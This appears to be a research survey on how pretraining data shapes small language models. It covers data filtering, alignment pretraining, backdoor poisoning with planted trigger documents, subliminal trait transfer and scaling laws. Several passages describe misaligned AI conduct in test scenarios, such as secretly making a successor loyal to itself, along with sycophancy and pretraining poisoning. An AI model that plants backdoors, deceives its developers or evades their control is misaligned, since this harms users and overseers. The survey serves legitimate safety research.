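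To make that choice sensibly, a model needs some information about what it has learned. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites evidence that larger models evaluate their own answers reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a result from OpenAI in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. A model's probabilities can indicate when it is likely to be wrong, even if Karpathy is right that nothing in pretraining represents truth as such.

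### Models trained on a fixed set of articles

*It's All Training* adapts the method of invented biographies to ordinary knowledge. Language models turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles into nearly 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and other exercises, with about 100 variations on each passage. A fifth of the question-writing requests were for questions where the right response was to refuse, correct the question or express doubt. The researchers then trained models from scratch on this text alone. The choice of articles largely determines which facts the models can learn, much as leaving a subject out of the training data can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model.

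The team asked the models "What do you know about...?" for 500 of the articles' subjects. Another model split the replies into single claims and checked them against Wikipedia. Among the claims that Wikipedia either supported or contradicted, the share supported was 79.3% for the team's 600-million-parameter model and 65.7% for Qwen3-0.6B, which had trained on over 200 times as many tokens. For the smallest model, with 56 million parameters, it was 42.9%.

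The more interesting test used 600 Wikipedia articles that were not in the collection. The team compared its largest model, which uses about 1 billion of its 13 billion parameters for each token, with OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses a similar number:

| Model and subjects | Declined to answer | Checkable claims that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed articles, subjects in the collection | 20% | 82% |
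| Fixed articles, other subjects | 67% | 62% |
| OLMoE, other subjects | 7% | 81% |

The model trained on fixed articles declined to answer far more often when a subject was not in its training articles, so it had learned something about the limits of its knowledge. But it still answered a third of the time on those subjects, and 38% of the checkable claims in those answers were wrong. It also declined to discuss a fifth of the subjects it had been trained on.

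The difference between 67% and 7% in the comparison with OLMoE is weaker evidence about honesty than it appears. OLMoE was trained on web text that probably covered many of these subjects, so it was often reasonable for it to answer. A fairer comparison would use questions about subjects absent from both models' training data, such as invented people.

The team also gave its models symbols to mark claims as certain or uncertain. In the largest model, the average share of supported claims was 50% when the symbols were mostly "certain" and 41% when they were mostly "uncertain". The smallest model's symbols didn't show which answers were more accurate. Its average was 17% either way, although it made slightly fewer claims when the symbols were mostly "uncertain".

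We can't tell from these results whether the refusals come from the fixed articles or from the examples of refusing. The team could find out by training another model on the same articles without those examples. That model might invent facts about unfamiliar people, as Zucchet and colleagues' model did. Their model was trained without examples of refusing, and it named specific employers for people who weren't in its training data as soon as it had learned the employers of those who were.

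## Changing the training text to see where good and bad conduct comes from

Nobody can remove a text from a finished model. Further training can teach an assistant to refuse questions about a subject, but the knowledge often stays in the parameters, and a little more training can bring it back. Conduct raises the same problem. If an assistant deceives its users, it might have learned this from novels about scheming robots, from the way people behave online or from post-training. To test the first explanation, researchers have to pretrain a model from random parameters without the novels and compare it with one that differs only in having trained on them.

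A network with a few million parameters can't follow the scenarios in these tests, so most of these experiments use models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters. These models are small compared with commercial ones, but a single training run can still cost tens of thousands of dollars.

### Leaving out a dangerous subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering the pretraining text can keep a model from learning hazardous biology. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained several terms from a list, about 8% of the total. They preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and replaced what they removed by repeating some of the remaining text.

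The researchers tested the models on knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. The standard multiple-choice test was easy to game, because always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%. So the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on subjects outside biology did not fall.

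Even after 10,000 steps of training on roughly 300 million tokens about the missing subject, the filtered models had much less knowledge of it than the unfiltered model. Safeguards added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of them stopped working even after training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which suggests that it had hidden the knowledge without removing it. But 300 million tokens is tiny compared with pretraining, so the result doesn't show that a filtered model can never learn the subject.

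When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models found it about as well as the unfiltered one. A post-training safeguard prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination held up when a model was both retrained and given a helpful passage. Adding false documents about the subject brought no clear benefit and sometimes raised the test scores.

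### Adding and removing text about AI

Filtering works well for facts that a model can't infer from anything else, but a model can pick up conduct from many kinds of text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models behave badly partly because their training text describes so many AIs that do. They call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*. A misaligned AI acts against the intentions of the people it works for.

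The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each costing about $35,000 to train. The first was the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*, with a different final stage of pretraining. For the second, they removed documents that discuss AI or portray intelligent machines as evil, about 9% of the text. The other two trained on unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, including news articles, research papers and film plots. These documents show an AI in a high-stakes situation doing the right thing for one model and the wrong thing for the other.

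To measure conduct, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on writing and podcasts about AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, an AI has to design its successor. It can make the successor loyal to its developers' goals, or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the same situations as the questions drawn from articles, but the researchers wrote no documents for the questions drawn from a textbook. These are the shares of misaligned choices:

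| Training text | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions | After post-training, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

All four models had the same post-training, and for the last two columns the prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

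Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, even on the textbook questions. The researchers suggest that the filtered model did worse because it had seen hardly any examples of AIs making difficult decisions.

The third row is odd because documents about misaligned AIs made the base model slightly worse, but after post-training that model did better than the one trained on ordinary text. When the researchers added such documents only in the last 1% of training, the model chose the misaligned action 74% of the time before post-training and 43% after. Perhaps a model that learns early what bad conduct looks like is easier to correct, but the researchers trained only one model for each condition. The error margins come from rewording the questions, so they don't include differences between training runs.

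Random guessing between two options scores 50%, so a model could get close to the ordinary base model's 45% without understanding the questions. The researchers presented the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first would also score 50%. The ordinary model favoured one position more strongly than the other models did, so some of its apparent misalignment may be confusion. Confusion can't explain the 9%, because a model has to tell the two actions apart nearly every time to get that score.

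It is less clear what the model with good examples had learned. The questions and the documents were about very similar situations, and the textbook questions had the same format and author. Stories in which AI characters behave well in everyday or fictional settings helped much less. OLMo-2 7B, an open model trained without any of these documents, scored 7.7% on the article questions with the same prompt, so ordinary training can lead to equally good answers. Choosing the right option on a test is also much easier than behaving well during a long task.

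### Whether the effect lasts

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a model about the size of the company's reasoning model o4-mini. After pretraining, one copy trained on 340 million tokens about aligned AIs, another on the same amount about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training.

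On the questions by Tice and colleagues, the copies ranked as expected, though with smaller gaps. In conversations, the two copies with extra documents behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the third. When the models acted as agents, their conduct did not differ significantly on average. On several tests, the copy trained on bad examples behaved better than the one trained on good examples. These results cast doubt on whether the multiple-choice scores predict conduct, at least when training on the documents comes after pretraining. Tice and colleagues used many more documents and spread them throughout pretraining, which this experiment did not test.

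Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied how easily later training overrides what a model learns from such documents. Their largest model had 110 billion parameters and had to assign ships to trade routes. They first trained it on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules even when this reduces profit, and then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that put profit first, the rate fell to 13%.

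The drop is less surprising than it looks, because those 164 examples were the only ones that showed which motive should take priority. Real post-training data probably contain some examples of this kind too. More worryingly, the model still explained and endorsed the charter as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

Tice and colleagues found that adding documents late in training gives most of the benefit, and their group, Geodesic Research, says it is moving away from full pretraining runs. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found a reason to continue full runs. They inserted short comments, in which an assistant reflects on the text according to a list of principles, into about 10% of the pretraining documents. They trained one model on these comments from the start and another only near the end.

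After the same post-training, the first model followed the principles better and chose fewer risky actions in moral dilemmas. Its advantage on the dilemmas was about 4 percentage points for models with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points for models with 3 billion. The larger models also trained on five times as much text, so the larger advantage may not be due to size. Late comments worked at least as well for resisting attempts to trick the model into harmful answers. The benefits shrank if the post-training examples weren't written in the same voice as the comments.

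The early model's advantage on dilemmas was again measured in tests with two options. Nobody has yet applied OpenAI's reasoning training and agent tasks to a model trained on good examples from the start.

A much smaller experiment shows that pretraining can also affect how far bad behaviour spreads after later training. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used artificial tasks, each with a good and a bad version. After pretraining, all the models learned the good versions, then the bad version of a single task. The bad behaviour spread further to other tasks when pretraining had included more bad versions. For the hardest task, the effect on other tasks rose from about 20% to 37% of the effect on the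 task itself.

### A few hundred planted documents

Training a hidden behaviour into a model can take far fewer documents than the millions that Tice and colleagues added. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of planting documents in the pretraining text so that a certain phrase sets off a behaviour. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The behaviour they chose was producing gibberish after the phrase, which they could measure during pretraining.

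The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using three random seeds for each condition. About 250 planted documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models much harder to attack.

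This is probably because ordinary text almost never contains the phrase, so training on more of it does little to weaken the association. The finding doesn't mean that 250 documents could make a model dishonest, because a huge amount of other text also bears on how an AI should behave. In another experiment, the researchers planted a different behaviour, switching from English to German, which slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text. They did not test whether the planted gibberish would survive the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

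### Traits that pass through meaningless data

Training text can also change a model's conduct without mentioning that conduct. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. In their best-known experiment, they told a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. A program discarded anything that wasn't a number. They then trained a student model, a copy of the teacher without the instructions, on the lists. After training, the student named that animal as its favourite more often than before. A harmful tendency might spread the same way, through data that look innocent to anyone who checks them.

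The smallest demonstration uses a network that recognises handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that have no meaning. One copy of the network, the teacher, learns to recognise digits using only the ten digit outputs. A second copy, the student, has the same starting weights as the teacher but trains only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

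*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated this with 100 random seeds. The students recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing, though individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

The student can do this because all 13 outputs depend on the same earlier layers. Learning the digits changed those layers in the teacher, which also changed its extra outputs. To match those extra outputs, the student has to change its own layers in a similar way, which makes its digit outputs useful too.

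Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about this. In plain words, if a student and a teacher have the same starting weights, a small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs can't point away from the teacher's weights, whatever data the student trains on. The argument is short for a single output and a loss of half the squared error. Let d be the small change that training made to the teacher's parameters, and let g hold the rates at which the output changes with each parameter. The teacher's output has then changed by about g · d, and the student's first step is

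step = learning rate × (g · d) × g

To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by d:

step · d = learning rate × (g · d)²

A square is never negative. With d = (3, 1), g = (1, −1) and a learning rate of 0.1, the step is (0.2, −0.2). The second parameter moves away from the teacher's value, but the student's overall distance from the teacher still falls from 3.16 to 3.05. If the two networks had different starting weights, their outputs would also differ for reasons unrelated to the teacher's training, and the argument would fail.

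The theorem covers only one training step, and it doesn't guarantee that the student learns any particular skill. Kitkana and Arora checked at each step whether matching the extra outputs also pushed the student towards recognising digits. It did in 78% of steps, though the push was very weak. When they removed that part of each update, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that many small pushes add up to the whole effect. Removing the push isn't a practical defence, because it requires knowing which trait to look for.

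Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, tested the importance of the shared starting point by raising the teacher's learning rate, which moves its weights further from the start:

| Teacher's learning rate | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 92% | 57% |
| 0.001 | 96% | 50% |
| 0.003 | 97% | 28% |
| 0.01 | 95% | 10% |

In the last row, the teacher still recognised digits well, and its extra outputs contained almost as much information about the digits as before, but the student could no longer use that information. Training a student on the average of two teachers with different starting weights also cut its accuracy, from 64% to 35%.

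In language models, the effect is much less reliable. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1. It depended on the size of the LoRA addition and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of a chat. One Qwen model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50% with the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt.

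The title of their paper is too general, since the effect also appears in the digit networks, which don't use LoRA. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes them. But the paper's results show that a trait can fail to transfer even when the student starts as a copy of the teacher.

When a teacher model's bias does transfer to a student model, most of the signal may be in a few tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compared how likely each token was with and without the teacher's bias. In an average answer, five tokens accounted for about 70% of the total difference.

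Subliminal learning is unlikely to explain the results of Tice and colleagues, because their synthetic documents came from other companies' models, which had different starting weights.

### Models trained only on old text

Filtering with a word list can miss documents. A more drastic filter removes everything written after a certain year. A model trained only on text from before 1913 should know nothing about computers or AI. Researchers also use such models to study the past without hindsight, or to test forecasts on events the model can't already know about. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models of pre-1918 Polish, mentions a series of twelve models the size of GPT-2 small, with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022.

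In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. The model scored 43% on a test of school science, compared with 51% for the largest GPT-2, which has less than a quarter as many parameters. Some of that gap may come from science that was unknown or taught differently in 1913.

Keeping out later knowledge was difficult. Scanned books contain library stamps, catalogue notes and web addresses from later years. An earlier model with 13 billion parameters and a training cutoff of 1930 could still name the US president of 1936. Post-training can also bring in modern language and attitudes, because people today or current models usually write the examples. Luo and colleagues therefore allowed only answers using words from an old source passage, plus common words such as "the".

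A test of the cutoff measured how well the model predicted descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Its predictions got worse for events after 1913, while a modern Llama model's stayed about the same.

*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) shows that this kind of test can miss text written after the intended cutoff. Liu trained a model with 983 million parameters on Chinese books selected as written before 1840. The first version of the collection, dated by a common method, effectively ended in 1644 but also contained text from the twentieth century. The final model found later events harder to predict, as it should. But when Liu added more court records to the training text of a smaller model, its predictions improved for events from the 1820s on, where those records begin. The test results therefore depend on how well the training text covers each period, and don't establish a single cutoff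 year. A separate check of the final collection still found text from after 1840, which none of the tests on the model had revealed.

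## Checking whether a finding from a small model holds for a large one

A controlled comparison can show that a change in the training text altered a small model's behavior, but the same change might not affect a large model. Researchers can check in three steps whether it does.

Researchers start by repeating the experiment at several model sizes and plotting the effect against the number of parameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, recommend a few widely spaced sizes. In one comparison, they estimated the trend from models with 4 million and 34 million parameters and tested it at 134 million. The small runs take little compute. If the amount of text grows in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, or 1,024 with 34 million.

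The next step is to look for the same mechanism in a large model with public weights, such as a Qwen or Llama model. If switching off a part of the small model has a certain effect, switching off its counterpart in the large one should have a similar effect.

Finally, researchers use the finding to predict a mistake that the large model should make, then check whether it does. Gao and colleagues did something similar when they used their bracket circuit to predict errors that dense models also made, though the dense models were no more capable than the model they had studied. This test also works on commercial models whose weights are secret.

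All three steps involve models larger than the original. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that experiments on small models can't by themselves show that their results hold for larger ones.

### Predicting the loss of a larger model

Loss is the easiest result to predict. A *scaling law* is a formula for how a result changes with the size of the model and the amount of text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the Chinchilla study, proposed this one:

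loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because most passages could continue in several ways. The two fractions are the extra loss that comes from a limited model and limited text. To find the five constants, researchers train many models and look for the values that fit the results best. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the original results from a published graph and got

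loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

For a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the fractions are 0.357 and 0.356, so the predicted loss is 2.53. These are the predictions for other sizes at 20 tokens per parameter:

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 3.44 | 3.2% |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 8.0% |
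| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 11.9% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.82 | 16.2% |

Each tenfold increase in size takes a hundred times as much computation, but the second increase lowers the loss by less than half as much as the first.

The constants in the original study were different:

loss = 1.6934 + 406.4 / N^0.3392 + 410.7 / D^0.2849

This also gives 2.53 for a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. But it implies that a model the size of Chinchilla should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the study used 20. The program that searched for the constants had stopped too early. The study also reported a very narrow margin of error. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs, and the study had fewer than 500.

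A good scaling law can predict the loss of models much larger than those used to fit it. Marin, a group that publishes its models and training methods, registered a forecast in advance for the loss of a model with 25 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. According to the notes to a smaller model in the series, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the forecast was within 0.2% and used 300 times less computation than the run itself. That is accurate, but loss changes so slowly at this size that a 0.2% difference in loss corresponds to about a 10% difference in computation, by the corrected Chinchilla formula.

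That slow change also makes long extrapolations ambiguous. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for constants that fitted each set at least as well as those found by the standard method. They then extrapolated the resulting formulas to 300 times the computation of the largest run. The formulas' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Their predictions of the loss itself differed much less. Training Marin's model with 14 times the computation would lower its loss by only about 4%, according to the corrected Chinchilla formula.

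Poorly chosen training settings can hide a scaling law. Earlier surveys found the laws unreliable in models with fewer than 100 million parameters, but Lourie and colleagues found them in models with as few as 4 million by searching more thoroughly for good settings, such as the learning rate. They saw no law when they tried four combinations of settings at each size, and got an accurate one only when they tried 256. Small models are more sensitive to these choices. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

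Even with good settings, the laws fitted to these small models were reliable only over about a tenfold increase in size. Beyond that, the prediction depends mostly on E, and estimates of E varied widely between samples of runs. This affected a comparison of two places to put normalisation in a transformer. The design that did worse in the experiments would eventually overtake the other as size increased if each had its own E, but not if they shared one.

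### From loss to abilities

A lower loss doesn't always mean a better score on a particular task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Scores on the others got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend.

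The text used to measure loss can also change the result. When researchers measured loss on the C4 dataset, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve faster than models trained on C4 on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code.

Loss is a much better guide to a model's abilities when the training text stays the same. Lourie and colleagues' 2026 study relies on earlier evidence that models trained on the same text have similar abilities if they have the same loss, even if their designs differ. A researcher can therefore use loss to compare two kinds of attention, but it is less suitable for comparing two training texts.

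### How often small models pick the better training text

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) directly tested how well results from small models predict which text is better for training a larger one. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 text collections, using three random seeds for each combination of size and collection. The 1,050 models took about 820,000 GPU hours, which would cost nearly $2.5 million at $3 an hour.

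The 25 collections were ranked by the models' average score on ten multiple-choice tests. For about 80% of the 300 pairs, models with 150 million parameters put the two collections in the same order as models with 1 billion. That is far better than the 50% expected from guessing, and each small run needed about 2% of the computation of a large one. But about 60 pairs came out in the wrong order, and a billion parameters is small by commercial standards.

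Some of those mistakes may be due to noise in the large-model results used to check the predictions. On most tests, the scores of billion-parameter models trained on the same collection could have a standard deviation as high as 2 percentage points. With that much variation, if one collection were better by 1 point, averages over three seeds would still favour the worse one about 27% of the time. Other mistakes come from *crossovers*, where one collection is better for small models and another for large ones. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the trends cross, but they could not easily separate real crossovers from noise.

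A scaling law can in principle predict a crossover because it uses the trend over several model sizes. But for the same amount of computation, none of the eight versions the team tried led to better decisions than ranking the collections at one size.

The choice of test mattered more. Small models predicted the order of the collections on the ARC-Easy science test with very little computation, but hardly predicted it on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. On two programming tests, the small models solved too few problems to rank the collections. When the team instead measured the probability that the models gave to the correct program, the small models predicted the order of about 80% of the pairs correctly. The same change did not help with mathematics.

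Better measures may help with reasoning too. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) introduces a measure that ordered 80.8% of pairs correctly for a target model of 1.2 billion parameters, using at most a hundredth of the computation of the best alternative it tested.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a small change in the learning rate can change which of two datasets produces the better model. They trained GPT-2 small on DCLM, a collection of web text, and on a version of DCLM with more duplicates removed. The original DCLM gave the better model at the lower of two similar learning rates, and the version with fewer duplicates did at the higher one.

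Their explanation starts from a single training step. With a learning rate of η, the change in loss on held-back text is roughly

change ≈ −η × a + η² × c

Here a measures how far the training text pushes the parameters in a direction that also helps with the held-back text, and c measures how quickly that benefit fades as the step gets longer. Suppose text A has a = 3 and c = 20, and text B has a = 2 and c = 5:

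| Learning rate | Change with text A | Change with text B | Better text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0280 | −0.0195 | A |
| 0.1 | −0.1000 | −0.1500 | B |

Developers of a large model would choose the best learning rate for whichever text they used, so Wang and colleagues wanted to use small models to predict how the texts would rank after such tuning. Tuning every small run would take a lot of compute, so they instead trained the small models with a learning rate 30 times lower than usual, which makes the second term negligible. The small models' ranking of 23 texts then had a correlation of over 0.95 with the ranking by tuned billion-parameter models.

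This complicates the rule that two models in a controlled comparison should have identical training settings. Such a comparison shows only what each text does under those settings, so a researcher has to repeat it with other settings to find out which text is better in general.

### Findings that carried over and findings that didn't

Several results in small models have held over a wide range of sizes. About 250 planted documents were enough to install a hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Induction heads appeared after about the same amount of training in models with 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

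*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes several experiments on the same series of models. A planted attack that made a model reveal its prompt already worked at 179 million parameters. Models of that size also answered questions about invented facts in their training text, though less accurately than larger ones. Including test questions in the training text raised every model's score, but it raised the larger models' scores more. Measuring this effect only in the smallest model would therefore have underestimated it for the larger ones.

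Other findings did not hold when models reasoned before answering. Many models that miscount the letters in a word count them correctly when they write out the steps. Errors in the context also stopped causing further errors in models that reasoned first.

Some abilities appear only above a certain size. In *Train Once, Answer All*, the model with 179 million parameters did not learn to solve the mathematical reasoning problems it was tested on, while those with 546 million or more did. Experiments on the smallest model therefore could not have shown which training texts help with such problems.

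In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), the ability to plan ahead grew with size across Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. To write "an accountant", a model has to choose "an" instead of "a" before it writes the noun. In models that planned, internal features for "accountant" were already active at that point and caused the model to write "an". The models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters had only the beginnings of this mechanism. When completing rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones rarely planned far ahead.

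Larger models can also behave worse. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports the share of unsafe replies from four Gemma-3 models:

| Parameters | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.2% |
| 4 billion | 8.6% |
| 12 billion | 15.6% |
| 27 billion | 14.5% |

One prompt asked how to exploit a teammate's fear of letting the team down. The smallest model refused, while the largest gave a strong warning and then step-by-step instructions. Extrapolating from the two smallest models would have missed most of the increase.

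Published models of different sizes may also differ in their training, so size may not be the cause of differences in their behavior. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in Google's Gemini models. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model, with average scores of 1.94 and 1.71. In generation 3.0, Pro was slightly less sycophantic than Flash, with scores of 1.46 and 1.53. A trend with size in one generation may therefore not hold in the next.

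### How a small experiment can mislead

Random seeds can cause differences between models that have nothing to do with the experiment. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* finds that models vary so much between seeds that, for predicting a large model's loss, training several small models is sometimes more useful than training a single bigger one.

A synthetic task can reward a method that ordinary text does not. With longer passages, induction heads appeared after fewer training steps on ordinary text but after more on a synthetic task. An experiment can also use a different kind of training from the one it is meant to study. König and colleagues point out that privacy researchers often fine-tune a model on the same text several times and then test whether it reveals that text. In pretraining, a model usually sees a text once and tends to forget what it saw early on, so the fine-tuned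 models make the privacy risk look greater than it is.

Too little training can make an important part of a model look useless, as when the twelve-layer network at first did no better than a one-layer network. It can also hide a trend. In the *DataDecide* results that Lourie, Hu and Cho examined, scores on BoolQ seemed unrelated to loss, but the models' losses covered only a narrow range. A trend appeared in another study with a wider range of losses.

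All-or-nothing scores can hide gradual improvement on multiple-choice tests, as they can on long sums, because the right answer can become much more probable without becoming the model's top choice. Marin reports that its models' accuracy stayed near chance in training runs of less than about 10²¹ operations, even though the probabilities of the right answers improved smoothly. By the compute rule, training a model with about 3 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes that many operations. Marin therefore predicts the probabilities first, then converts them into accuracy using results from other models.

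Even so, a smoother measure can't reveal an ability the small model lacks. König and colleagues argue that researchers can't study an emergent behaviour in models below the size at which it appears.

### Whether different networks learn the same circuits

Looking for a small model's mechanism in a large one assumes that both networks solve the problem the same way. Induction heads are the best evidence for this assumption, since they appear in models of many sizes. Networks trained on modular addition are less consistent, because the frequencies they use change with the random seed and many of the networks don't arrange the numbers in circles.

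Evidence on planning is also mixed. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes to find information about later words, then tested whether the models used that information. The test was *activation patching*, which replaces some of a model's internal numbers with those it produces when processing a different text.

In all three model families the paper examined, larger models had information about later words at the line break. But the strength of this information, and the layers that contained it, varied considerably between families. Whether a model that had this information also used it at that point depended on the model's size and design.

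Networks can share a general method but carry it out in different places, so a researcher who looks only in the layer where a small model does something may miss it in a large one.

### Small models in safety research

Safety researchers disagree about how much to rely on *toy models*, small models built to study one problem in isolation. Many of the practical problems that Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind now prefers to study arise only in models capable enough to carry out a long task or detect that they are being tested.

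Results from simple tests may also fail to carry over. For example, stories about well-behaved AIs improved smaller models' multiple-choice answers but not how OpenAI's more capable model behaved as an agent.

Lourie and colleagues argue for small models because they take so little compute that researchers can do hundreds of runs, enough for statistical checks that would be impractical at full size. They also expect conclusions about a network's design to transfer well if the small models are properly tuned, because large models are less sensitive to their settings. Gao and colleagues can follow every connection in a small circuit. They also found that making a sparse model wider, without adding nonzero weights, made it both more capable and easier to interpret, so researchers have some room to use models larger than the smallest ones.

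Researchers who study large models directly usually have to compare models that companies have already trained, and these differ in many ways at once. König and colleagues note that newer models need much less computation to reach a given test score. This could be due to better designs or to training text that developers have increasingly adapted to the tests. A controlled experiment on small models can separate these causes, but the answer may change with size.

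A claim about how a particular commercial model behaves has to be tested on that model. Testing whether a certain kind of training text causes a behaviour requires a controlled comparison, which few groups can afford to run repeatedly at full size. Small models are most useful for these comparisons, but the results are also the hardest to extrapolate to large models. Lourie and colleagues defend small experiments only for changes in the network, because changing the text breaks the link between loss and ability that their method relies on.
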